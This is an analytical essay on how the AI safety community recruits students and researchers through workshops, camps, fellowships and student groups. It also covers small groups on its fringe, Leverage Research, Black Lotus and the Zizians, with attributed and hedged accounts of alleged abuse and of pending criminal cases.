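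In 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training funded by MIRI for potential AI safety researchers. Scott Garrabrant attended with a year left in his mathematics PhD. He had already made some progress on MIRI's problems and was torn between joining MIRI and taking an academic post. Afterwards he finished the PhD in five months and joined MIRI that December. He thinks without the programme he would most likely have joined about half a year later, though he might have taken the academic post.

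By June 2017 CFAR had 894 alumni. CFAR (2017) counted 159 of them (18%) as being on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one, partly because of CFAR. Of these, 34 had worked with MIRI or at another AI or effective altruist organisation. Another 28 were heading for technical AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet, and 32 were counted mainly for donating at least $5,000 or planning to give at least 5% of their income. About half the alumni never answered the survey, so CFAR probably missed some successes. But its staff were also assessing their own work, and they gave credit for good that alumni had yet to do.

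CFAR estimated that its programmes on AI had about 3.3 times as much effect per participant as its ordinary workshops. The difference could be due to who attended. CFAR interviewed and profiled 22 of its most promising alumni, and all 12 who worked on AI safety had known about the subject before they came. It was already a major focus for eight of them. In Lofland and Stark's terms, many were verbal converts, and CFAR gave them several days of intensive interaction with people who had already changed their lives. Among the alumni CFAR counted as successes, 29% had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of other respondents.

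People who came to CFAR workshops to learn clear thinking did not necessarily know that some of the staff hoped they would go on to work on AI. Late in 2016, CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, one reader was relieved that CFAR would be open about its goals, but worried that it would attract fewer people, since the old pattern had been "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk". Leah later described the old approach as putting thoughtful, driven people into a workshop and getting possible researchers out, though she had taught at CFAR for a year for other reasons. She thought a newer version of CFAR cared more about exploration.

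CFAR and MIRI also ran four-day workshops for computer scientists from February 2018, about nine times a year and with about 15 participants each. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes them as a mixture of rationality exercises and discussions of forecasting and technical research. Staff said they would be happy if a participant joined MIRI or another organisation, or discovered that AI safety didn't suit them.

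For at least one participant, the workshop was also part of a job application. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur recalls telling the recruiter that he found this situation complicated. MIRI turned him down a few days later. Someone from MIRI's side confirmed that the decision was based on the workshop, and said this was reasonable because the workshop had shown that he lacked background in the field. Employers are entitled to reject applicants for that reason, but a workshop on how people reason works best when participants admit their doubts and confusions, which job applicants have good reason to hide.

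### Camps for teenagers

Other programmes reached people years before they could apply for a job. CFAR had helped to run two summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers, SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR. The Atlas Fellowship later offered 100 people aged 13 to 19 a summer programme in Berkeley and a scholarship of up to $50,000. More than 4,000 people applied in 2022. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the fellowship.

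*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street, describes the 12 days that Evan Osgood, from Cincinnati, spent in a former sorority house. He placed bets with paper clips as currency, competed to get an Apple Watch to the highest elevation within three hours, and heard alignment researchers talk about their work. He left convinced that alignment was a serious problem. He also learned that the world had around 100 AI safety researchers, about a third of the best estimate for technical researchers in 2022. He now researches attacks against language models.

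Another participant, whom the magazine calls Alice, had a much worse time. She alleges that on the last night, while the others sang karaoke, an instructor took her into another room and argued that biology might explain why men do better at logical work. He set a timer and told her she could go when it rang, so there was no pressure to stay. When it rang she was crying, and she stayed to argue. She says that three men challenged her beliefs in this way over the two weeks. She has since kept her distance from effective altruism. The instructor seems to have thought about pressure, since he set a timer, but a teenager far from home may not feel free to walk out on a member of staff.

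Samuel Ratnam attended Atlas and Non-Trivial, an online programme for high-school students with scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. He says Non-Trivial's worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He still went back as a facilitator and tried to persuade the next group about AI safety. He now does alignment research and lives in a house with others who care about it.

Three former students' accounts are too few to show how most participants felt. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, seven of the 329 respondents named ESPR among the four most important influences on their careers, and six named Atlas. Those are respectable numbers for such small programmes, but some of the teenagers who attended were still at school or university in 2023, so it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

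### Career advice and student groups

80,000 Hours used its website and free calls with advisers to help people who were already choosing a career. The recruiting organisations also recruited for one another. Peter McIntyre, a medical student in Australia, attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015 and stayed for a month as an intern. Two years later he was directing coaching at 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours rated the career changes it had influenced on a scale from 0.1 to 10. CFAR tried the same scale on its alumni and found it only slightly useful. CFAR judged that someone who founds and runs a charity can matter more than a hundred times as much as someone who gives it $5,000. Nobody could say whether to rate the founder 10, 80 or 200, so the total depended mostly on guesses about a few people.

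Student groups were cheaper and reached more people. Open Philanthropy's respondents named them more often than any other influence in 2023. A group might have a stall at the freshers' fair, give away books and pizza, and offer an introductory "fellowship", a reading course with weekly discussions. Members could then go on to retreats and conferences.

The Centre for Effective Altruism supported many of these groups with grants and mentors. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the group at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that some mentors were "proselytize-y". The group's stated aim was to introduce students to ideas, but she found it hard to do that without also telling them which careers to choose. She still found the ideas interesting but resigned because she disliked how instrumental she felt.

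### From a reading group to a job

After 2020 a student could move from one programme to the next with few gaps. Adam Kaufman is a fairly clear example. At Harvard he joined a reading group that used AI Safety Fundamentals, a course of readings that the training charity BlueDot Impact also runs online. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at one of the Harvard group's retreats. He then applied to MATS, worked at Redwood as part of the programme, took time off university, and has been at Redwood since.

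The reading group and the retreat let people find out whether they liked the subject and the company without committing much. MATS selected people more strictly for its fellowship, which in 2026 lasted 12 weeks and, according to MATS, came with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. Applicants filled in a form that took an hour or two, and those who got further went through some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor.

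MATS also wanted people who work on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes one way it tried to measure this in the summer 2026 applications. Applicants ranked the risks from AI, and MATS scored them from 0 to 100 by how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. A low score could mean that an applicant had barely thought about the subject, or that they had thought about it for years and disagreed with the reference ranking.

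MATS made offers to about 5.5% of its applicants for summer 2026. It says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If that also holds for the new fellows, about 4% of applicants will enter the field through MATS. Some of the others will apply again or find another way in. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, was rejected by FHI and the Center on Long-Term Risk before he joined the MATS pilot programme.

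The 80% figure may be too high, because people with good news answer such surveys more readily. In an earlier survey of its first four cohorts, MATS heard from 72 people, 46% of participants, and 78% of the respondents were working on alignment. If none of the others were, the true share would be 36%, though it was probably well above that. MATS itself warns that its 2025 alumni survey was heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

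EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary compilation, puts the share of BlueDot's 2022 reading-course cohort working full-time in AI safety at 37%. A course that people choose because they already want to enter a field should have a high share even if it teaches them nothing.

Personal ties still mattered in hiring. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". A retreat therefore has an advantage over a reading list that teaches the same arguments, because students meet people who may later hire them.

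### Recruitment and research in the same hands

Most of the people who described these programmes had helped to run them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at them from outside in a 2024 study of the field's "epistemic culture", the shared values and habits by which a community decides what it knows. *First Monday*, an internet research journal, published it in a special issue on AI and power. Ahmed worked on the project at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, which lists four colleagues. Ahmed also studied how alignment researchers do their jobs with the same four people.

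They examine how the community develops and spreads its ideas through its web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions. They mainly argue that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's papers in the evenings. The student then notices that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

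It is plausible that a forecast of early superintelligence persuades a student to enter the field, that the student writes papers assuming something like that forecast, and that the papers go up on a forum that helps recruit the next student. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, heard of a similar pattern when he asked researchers why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues. According to Transformer, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

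It is less clear how far this sets AI safety apart. Economists also teach students, hire the ones who share their methods, and advise governments. The loop is a problem mainly if it hides mistakes, and the study does not compare the community's errors with those of another field. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers a little evidence on this. It examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. One person coded the papers, and ten is a small sample, but independent checks are probably uncommon.

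Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the culture described in the study with driving much of today's research and policymaking. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the editors of the special issue were worried about a different group, a few industrialists whose wealth and ideology, they argued, limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. The two concerns overlap where AI companies employ the community's recruits.

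### Criticism during the funding boom

In 2022 student groups had more money than ever. The most detailed criticism of them came from someone who had become sympathetic to effective altruism despite them. The critic had read much of the Sequences before university and should have been an easy recruit. But the local group invited new students to book a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice, and this reminded the critic of student religious societies. Older members who never tried to persuade the critic of anything eventually did more to win the critic over.

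Several of the critic's friends had also stayed away. One went to an introductory talk and felt she couldn't be only partly involved, so she didn't join. She now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. Another raised objections in the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built the later sessions on the claims he had disputed.

Some organisers read their pitch from a prepared script, and some kept notes on students, without asking them, in the kind of database that sales teams use. One admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. The critic was struck that many organisers didn't see why anyone would mind.

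The main worry was that groups would keep eager students and lose critical ones. Suppose two students come to a first session. One has met plenty of people with strange ideas and finds flaws in the argument. The other has no idea what to do with his life and is delighted to be offered a purpose and a circle of friends. An organiser whose success depends on producing highly engaged members will naturally spend more time with the second student. If most groups do this, the movement gradually loses the people who are best at finding its mistakes. Those who remain may not notice, because students who leave after one session rarely explain why.

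Fast growth makes this worse. Suppose each organiser recruits ten committed members in a year and then stops, and two of those ten become organisers the next year. Starting with one organiser, the group gains 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 members over five years. More than half of the 310 members have then joined within the past year, and the people teaching newcomers have been members for about a year themselves.

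The critic accepted that one person who works on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who only think it sounds important. But if the best safety researchers are unusually careful thinkers, a group that puts off careful thinkers loses the recruits it most needs. The movement's leaders had also recently listed policy experts, managers and people with good judgement about priorities as scarcer than technical AI researchers.

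A Cambridge organiser who had done this work since 2015 mostly agreed. At one freshers' fair, where 2,000 to 3,000 students passed, people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three call effective altruism a cult. Another reader didn't think the movement should change its methods because of a few sarcastic 18-year-olds, and would rather hear from capable people who shared its aims but had still decided against it. This reader also pointed out that the two students were invented, and that one could just as easily imagine a sceptic who likes the group and a follower who wanders off to another stall.

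That objection is fair, and nobody had data to settle it. But ignoring a newcomer's objection, as happened to the critic's friend in the introductory fellowship, is a mistake whatever its effect on recruitment. Some remedies would also have been easy. The critic suggested giving free pizza to people who had dropped out in return for their honest opinion, and avoiding anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. A meetup in Boston lent books instead of giving them away, which looked less like handing out Bibles and gave people a reason to finish them.

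### After FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. The fund had spent a good deal of its money on recruitment, through Atlas and other projects, so organisers had less to spend after it closed. Some of the community's methods also changed at about this time. MIRI says that as of 2023 it was not actively planning more workshops for computer scientists. Students at Harvard and elsewhere had groups for AI safety alone, which asked them to care about one problem rather than adopt a whole outlook on charity.

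The collapse was probably not the only cause of this. The Cambridge organiser had already come to prefer groups built around a single problem, because they required a more manageable commitment. ChatGPT was also released in the same month, and after that a student could worry about AI without first reading any moral philosophy.

80,000 Hours has since made AI its focus, but some of its staff still want to teach effective altruism alongside it. They argue that nobody yet knows which work on AI will help, so the field needs people who keep asking what is right and can change course. One reader replied that effective altruist work on AI safety had become a "talent program for Anthropic" and that young members were afraid to disagree. Another said that, in their experience, effective altruists did a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work and made up more than 80% of the people on the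 scrappiest projects this reader had joined. Both could be right, since the same programmes supply staff to the companies and the small non-profits.

### The programmes of 2026

Some student groups had to start again. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania, he joined the effective altruism group's online chat and found nobody there. By 2024 all the organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", so the group's success at recruiting had left it with nobody to run it. Hassan revived it, and when he asked online for advice, someone told him that a student group was a "force multiplier" that could create "value-aligned, high-agency kids". He makes the same argument, though he also hopes the club will be fun. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away, but is now considering AI safety.

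MATS went from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. A newer kind of programme recruits people who can reach the public. In July, nearly 60 content creators moved into Lighthaven, the Rationalist community's conference centre in Berkeley, for a month-long bootcamp named Plz Don't Kill Us. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, fellows lived there free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave. The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, came up with the idea, and MIRI partly funded the bootcamp.

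The organisers kept telling the fellows that they didn't have to make videos about AI. Fernandez said that anyone who doesn't try very hard to avoid running "an indoctrination camp" will end up running one by accident. Tyler Alterman, a fellow whose years of overwork had ended in depression, thought many effective altruists put people off by becoming a "cause robot", as he had. He thought anyone who wants influence in AI safety should focus on what makes them passionately human.

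This approach was more relaxed than the scripts of 2022, but the organisers still hoped to befriend people who might become famous. keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI, said they could call on those people later if they ever needed to. A creator who knows this can decide whether the free month is worth it. Living for a month among people who fear extinction from AI, with visits from Yudkowsky and others, may also have influenced the fellows more than any instruction about what to post. It is too early to know whether many will keep talking about AI, or whether their audiences will listen.

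### Who stays

All these programmes can count their applicants, graduates and job placements fairly easily. Whether someone is still in the field five years later takes longer to establish, and by then many other things have affected them. A person who soon leaves the field can therefore count as a success at every earlier stage. In 2026 an organiser who had spent the summer among AI safety researchers in Berkeley complained that the field put much less effort into what happens after people arrive. One newcomer there had been well connected and almost sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career.

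Growth can also hide how many people leave. Suppose a programme doubles in size each year, and 90% of its graduates are still in the field after one year, 70% after two and 50% after three.

| Years since the programme | Graduates | Still in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 350 | 275 (79%) |

MATS could truthfully say that nearly 80% of its alumni work in AI safety even if half of them left the field within three years. These numbers are hypothetical, and alumni may stay far longer. To find out, MATS would need to publish the figure for each cohort separately and follow up with alumni who don't respond.

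People also get stuck between programmes. Some who finished BlueDot's course a few years ago thought a series of courses would make them researchers, but then couldn't get into MATS or similar programmes. Some MATS fellows didn't know what to do next either. One field-builder who talked to them blamed organisers who had never done research themselves, and suggested that anyone who wants to guide newcomers should first spend six months trying to do research, if only to learn how often projects fail.

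People in mid-career have more to lose if a move into AI safety goes wrong, because they may have a spouse, children and a good job in another city. They have also worked elsewhere, and will notice a manager who gives vague instructions or forgets to reply. A reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that funders insure people who leave a job to start a recruitment project. Anyone who failed and couldn't find decent work would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected most of them to find another job within months, so the insurance would cost little. It would also make leaving less risky, which few of the field's programmes have tried to do.

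## Small groups in which commitment turned harmful

A few small groups on the edges of the AI safety community did much more damage than burnout, after which most people can go back to an ordinary job. Former members have described panic attacks, alleged sexual abuse, and colleagues who feared one another's demons. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to one group with murder.

Brennan's study, published in August 2025, is the fullest account of these groups. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups, as well as others who knew the early Rationalist community. Brennan estimates that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and does not name those that seem to have harmed nobody.

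### An insider's interviews

Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of the interviewees well, including exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People who would have distrusted an outside reporter talked freely to Brennan, who understood their jargon. Brennan also asked what an ordinary day in the group was like, and so learned things that an outsider looking for crimes would probably have missed. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down.

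The same closeness limits the study. Brennan mostly reached people in or near one social circle, who had to go on living among the people they described. Many are anonymous, so nobody else can check their stories. Brennan reports what "most" or "several" thought without giving numbers, and "most" of ten people could mean only six. The article includes no reply from the leaders of Leverage Research or from Brent Dill, who led a group called Black Lotus, so its accounts of both groups are one-sided.

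There is even less evidence about the Zizians. Brennan knew of no former members, and members tend to cut themselves off from old friends. Brennan's account of life inside the group therefore comes from people who watched it from nearby.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organisation divided into many small research groups. Their projects ranged from writing articles on the broad course of human history to launching a cryptocurrency. Some groups stayed fairly normal to the end, while others became abusive.

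Much of the trouble at Leverage began with Connection Theory, a psychological theory its researchers developed that was meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. They drew charts of these processes to find the source of a person's problems. They also practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly resolves to tell the truth and then says what they really believe. People tried to live by the results. Someone who was briefly annoyed with their partner might report not loving them, take this as a discovery, and end the relationship.

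The researchers noticed that the theory didn't explain everything, so they tried other methods, including bodywork. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many eventually came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate people's minds. Even routine chores, such as deciding who would pick up the groceries, could require working around a colleague's beliefs about magic. These beliefs combined with existing quarrels, and the organisation split into factions that performed rituals against each other.

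Zoe Curzi, who worked there, had described something similar in a long 2021 essay. The journalist Max Read quotes her account of group "debugging" sessions, which lasted two to six hours. The term was borrowed from programming and meant finding and fixing faults in a person's thinking. Her faction would try to describe a demon that a rival group had planted in its members, and then remove it. She also recalled that the staff "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government". Her essay and Brennan's interviews both describe the demons and the factions. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because some of Brennan's interviewees had probably read the essay, which had been public for four years.

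Curzi's colleagues were free to resign, but by then many of them depended on Leverage for nearly everything. They lived together, which saved money, and mostly socialised and dated within the organisation. Leverage also arranged their meals and transport and handled their post. If a debugging session brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage made sure the person was looked after, which was kind but meant that the care came from the organisation that had helped cause the crisis. Some researchers found themselves helpless in the wider world after they left.

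Leverage also disliked firing people, so it moved those who were a poor fit to another group, even if the work was harming them or they were harming others. The groups kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was going wrong elsewhere, and the unhealthy ones began to suspect sabotage. Outsiders unintentionally made this worse. At rationalist parties, staff had to defend or apologise for Leverage when they would rather have made small talk, so they went to fewer parties.

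Interviewees who had been at Leverage insisted that no single person was to blame. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. If they are right, removing a bad leader would not have fixed Leverage, although its leaders were still responsible for the secrecy and the housing.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation. In her view, one of the main differences is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

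### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, to write about her time at MIRI and CFAR, which were much closer to the centre of the community. In the passages Read quotes, she describes psychotic breaks that also involved demons, and people with power "debugging" those below them. She and others grew distant from old friends and family, "who didn't understand how high-impact the work we were doing was".

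The blogger Scott Alexander didn't deny that people connected with MIRI and CFAR had become psychotic, but he disagreed with Taylor about the cause. He mostly blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI. He said Taylor had belonged to this circle, and alleged that its members encouraged one another to take drugs and to distrust MIRI, CFAR and psychiatrists. Taylor disputed this account in a second post. Neither of them was a neutral witness, and no outside body seems to have examined the question.

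Brennan is fairly positive about CFAR, which mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and kept those that seemed to help. But Brennan adds that CFAR had at times blurred the line between developing its courses, managing its staff and giving them therapy, which fits part of Taylor's complaint. Unlike a volunteer who came for an hour, an employee whose manager examined their motives had to return to work with that manager the next day.

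### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. Its members used several shared frameworks, including one based on *Mage: The Ascension*, a tabletop role-playing game. The frameworks were meant to help them cut through social convention and take charge of their lives. Dill was thought to understand the frameworks best, which gave him a good deal of control over the others.

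He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and each other. He said men made their choices mostly to get sex, and women to get resources for their children. When someone outside the camp was popular or respected, he would point out, or make up, ways they exploited weaker people. Members who accepted this had no reason to ask outsiders for advice.

Dill also had a way of handling objections. According to Brennan, when a follower complained about his behaviour, he would ask a few others to talk to the person about it. If three of them told him he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. Suppose that each of four followers has only a one in four chance of siding with Dill. The chance that at least one of them does is

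1 − (3/4)⁴ = 0.68.

About two times in three, a friend would tell the person who complained that Dill was right, even though most of the camp would probably have said he was wrong.

Some followers came to think he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed. It seemed to follow that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to cure him, and some thought this included sex. People who see an evening off as a loss of lives reason the same way, but about humanity's survival rather than one man's future achievements.

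Brennan describes Dill as an alleged rapist and also mentions violations of sexual boundaries and members being coerced into taking drugs. One interviewee thought the cynical ideology had done more harm than either, and took a long time to trust other people again.

Members also had good experiences at Black Lotus. One man had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked 16-hour days, ran a team of a dozen people and found that he was good at it. Another member still cherished what the camp had been like when Dill wasn't there. So the abuse seems to have depended on Dill much more than anything at Leverage depended on one person. But members who were treated well might remember the camp fondly anyway, because they would have seen less of the abuse.

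### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer, moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI safety. She went to events at MIRI and CFAR, where a senior person told her she would probably be "net negative" for the cause, meaning she would do more harm than good. By 2019 she had turned against both organisations and accused them of serious wrongdoing. That November, she and three others wearing Guy Fawkes masks blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Police arrested all four, and they later sued the county over their treatment. Rationalists put up a website to warn people about her.

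The press calls the people around LaSota Zizians. They don't use the name or consider themselves a group, though the authorities describe her as their leader. New Humanist reports that they never numbered more than a dozen. Most are transgender, and most are strict vegans who regard killing animals as something close to murder. LaSota argued on her blog that the two halves of the brain are separate people, each of which may be good or not, and that very few people have even one good half. She and some friends tried to put one half of their brains to sleep at a time. One of those friends allegedly died by suicide during the experiments.

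The group's members gradually lost touch with other people. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events, and the group's beliefs put many people off. Members couldn't afford Bay Area rents, so they lived on boats and later in trailers and trucks on land belonging to Curtis Lind, a landlord in his eighties. Lind eventually tried to evict them over unpaid rent. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months.

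Their best-known belief concerns decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on chance or on other people. LaSota drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Roughly, people who follow it choose as though others had already predicted their choice. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 of damage. Once he has made the threat, paying is cheaper. But if he can tell beforehand who will pay, he will threaten only those people, so always refusing may be better. If people who pay receive one threat a year, refusing is cheaper as long as people who refuse receive fewer than one every ten years.

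This is a respectable argument, and philosophers disagree about how far it goes. The Zizians' version, according to Brennan, was that a person should always escalate when threatened, which is a much worse policy. If each fight costs the equivalent of $1 million in injuries or prison time, fighting is better than paying only if the resulting reputation cuts threats to fewer than one in 10,000 years. The policy also deters only people who know about it in advance. A police officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's policy, so it can't have discouraged the stop.

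### The criminal cases

News reports often link the Zizians to six deaths, but two of the dead were members of the group who were shot by other people. Lind shot Emma Borhanian in November 2022 while, by his account, several tenants were attacking him. One of them ran him through with a sword, but he survived. A border agent shot Ophelia Bauckholt in January 2025. Read's description of the group as implicated in at least six murders is therefore misleading, although prosecutors hold two of Lind's alleged attackers legally responsible for Borhanian's death.

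| Who died | When | Who is charged | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | November 2022 | Two alleged attackers of Lind | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, a couple in Pennsylvania | 31 December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies it |
| Curtis Lind | 17 January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Charged with murder |
| David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent | 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; possible death penalty |
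| Ophelia Bauckholt | 20 January 2025 | Nobody reported | None |

News reports up to November 2026 mention no conviction for any of these deaths.

Youngblut was driving when Maland pulled the car over in Vermont. *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire on the agents. The defence disputes the official account, and Youngblut's lawyer wrote in a filing that there were reasons to doubt the accuracy and forthrightness of what law enforcement had said (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September a federal judge held the first hearing in just over a year. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that she was worried the government was taking too long to share its evidence. She set another hearing for 23 November.

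The case against Michelle Zajko, who is charged with killing her parents, rests on many pieces of circumstantial evidence. The district attorney admitted that "we don't have a smoking gun" (PhillyVoice, *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing*, 2026). He says that shell casings from her parents' house match a gun once fired at her home in Vermont, that she left her phone at her home on the night of the killings, and that investigators found a list she had made of mistakes in covering up the crime. He also says that someone else took part, but he doesn't know who. Zajko wrote in an open letter in 2025, "I didn't murder my parents." She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026).

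Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner found them living in trucks on his property. She faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, and none of her reported charges is for a killing. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that she will represent herself. Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, which is openly hostile to her, also reports that she has pleaded not guilty, that Maryland has suspended its own cases against her and Blank, and that Blank is free. Her lawyer argued in October that she had already spent about 20 months in custody, nearly as long as any likely sentence.

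LaSota has said little publicly about the deaths since her arrest, at least in the coverage of these hearings. Outside a Maryland courthouse in January 2026, she accused prosecutors of violating the defendants' right to a speedy trial and of pressing them to commit perjury by accepting plea deals. She, Zajko and Blank told the judge they wanted to prepare their defence together, and he agreed.

### Outward tasks and inward talk

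Brennan's main finding is that groups tended to function well when their members wrote papers for outsiders, learned to program or built things, and tended to become harmful when members spent many hours discussing psychology, especially their own relationships. Brennan's main example of a demanding group that turned out well is Benton House, where Blume learned to program.

This is plausible. A computer program either runs or crashes, whatever the programmer's friends think of it, but there is no such test for a theory about why a housemate is secretly resentful, and the housemate's denial can count as further proof. Brennan also observes that five hours of talking can make any small conflict feel enormous and impossible to solve. An outside task gives people something else to do, and usually brings them into contact with customers or readers who don't share their theories.

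Ten interviews can't establish this pattern, though, largely because the comparison is between groups and there are few of them. Suppose Brennan had compared six groups, three harmful and three healthy, and only the harmful ones talked about psychology. If psychology had nothing to do with harm, a split that neat would still occur by chance once in 20 times. If one of the harmful groups had instead been busy with outside tasks, the chance would rise to one in five. Brennan also arrived at the pattern after hearing the interviews, so they can't be used to test it.

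The Zizians may well be an exception to Brennan's pattern. Before the violence, they had bought an old tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to California, a task with an unusually clear test of success. The interviewee who came closest to stating the pattern, describing a group of friends behind blackout curtains with a lot of drugs, didn't think the Zizians fitted it. Brennan "kind of" thinks they do. Black Lotus also succeeded in building its camp in the desert, but this did not protect the people Dill allegedly abused. The task did help the man who ran the construction, so outside work may protect those who do it more than it protects the whole group.

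Trouble in a group can also cause long discussions. A group that is already falling apart has much more to discuss than friends who get on well, who have little reason to spend ten hours discussing the last chip. A researcher would need diaries or messages from the time to tell which came first.

The best evidence for the contrast comes from inside Leverage. Its research groups shared an employer, a culture and often a house, but the team that launched the Reserve cryptocurrency was among the healthier ones. Even at the time, people at Leverage thought the groups that held long debugging sessions were more like cults. However, nobody had assigned people to these groups at random, and those who were struggling may have been drawn to the psychology groups or ended up there after failing elsewhere. The hypothesis is plausible and has some support, and it would be easy enough to test on other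 kinds of groups, such as start-ups and theatre companies.

### Beliefs or coercion

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that the core of the problem in their groups was what they had believed, although they agreed that isolation had made things worse. They took pains to say that their experience did not match a view that Brennan attributes to many academics, without naming any. On that view, members of a harmful group obey because of threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a leader's manipulation, and the group's beliefs mostly serve as excuses.

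The dispute affects how friends should try to help a member. If beliefs are to blame, they should argue with the ideas, but if isolation is to blame, they would do better to offer a place to stay and avoid discussing decision theory.

As evidence for the role of beliefs, Brennan points out that the Zizians had argued for their decision theory seriously and coherently long before anyone bought a weapon. Brennan also says that Snyder, who allegedly killed Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had no opportunity to coerce him. But according to Read, Snyder had applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut two months before the killing. He therefore had a close tie to someone in the group, as the network models of recruitment would predict, though this doesn't show that anyone pressured him.

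Brennan is more certain than the evidence allows. She admits that anything her article says about the Zizians is speculative, but then calls her sources "unequivocal" that the group's decision theory caused their actions. No court has yet decided who committed these killings, let alone why. Ordinary motives are also possible. Lind had been trying to evict the group, and he was going to be the main witness against his alleged attackers. Prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying, a motive that doesn't require any theory of blackmail.

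The interviewees' explanations should be read with some caution too. The Buddhists Snow studied revised their memories to fit what they had since come to believe, and people who leave a group can do the same. Someone who says "I believed it" or "they made me" could be right, but both explanations are also comforting. The first lets people still see themselves as having made a choice, which is probably easier to live with than having been controlled, and the second relieves them of some of the blame.

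The two causes may also be impossible to separate, because each seems to have produced the other. The Zizians lost sleep because of their theory about the halves of the brain, and Brennan thinks the lost sleep made it harder for them to reason. They thought most people were not good, which gave them a reason to avoid most people, and they then had few people left who might have told them they were wrong. Brennan says people judge whether a belief is reasonable by checking with those around them, so a person who meets four believers and no critics will conclude that everyone agrees.

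The ideas alone can't explain the harm, since many rationalists have read about timeless decision theory and New Humanist reports that most of them treated such ideas only as thought experiments. The journalist Io Dodds, who is transgender and considers herself close to the movement, told the magazine that discovering its ideas had felt like vertigo, and that "it felt like the world was at stake". Her need to devote her life to the cause faded as her transition progressed and she found other things to hold on to. She thinks most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when a logical argument reaches a monstrous conclusion, such as that a wicked person no longer counts as a person. New Humanist suggests that some Zizians had learned to ignore this alarm.

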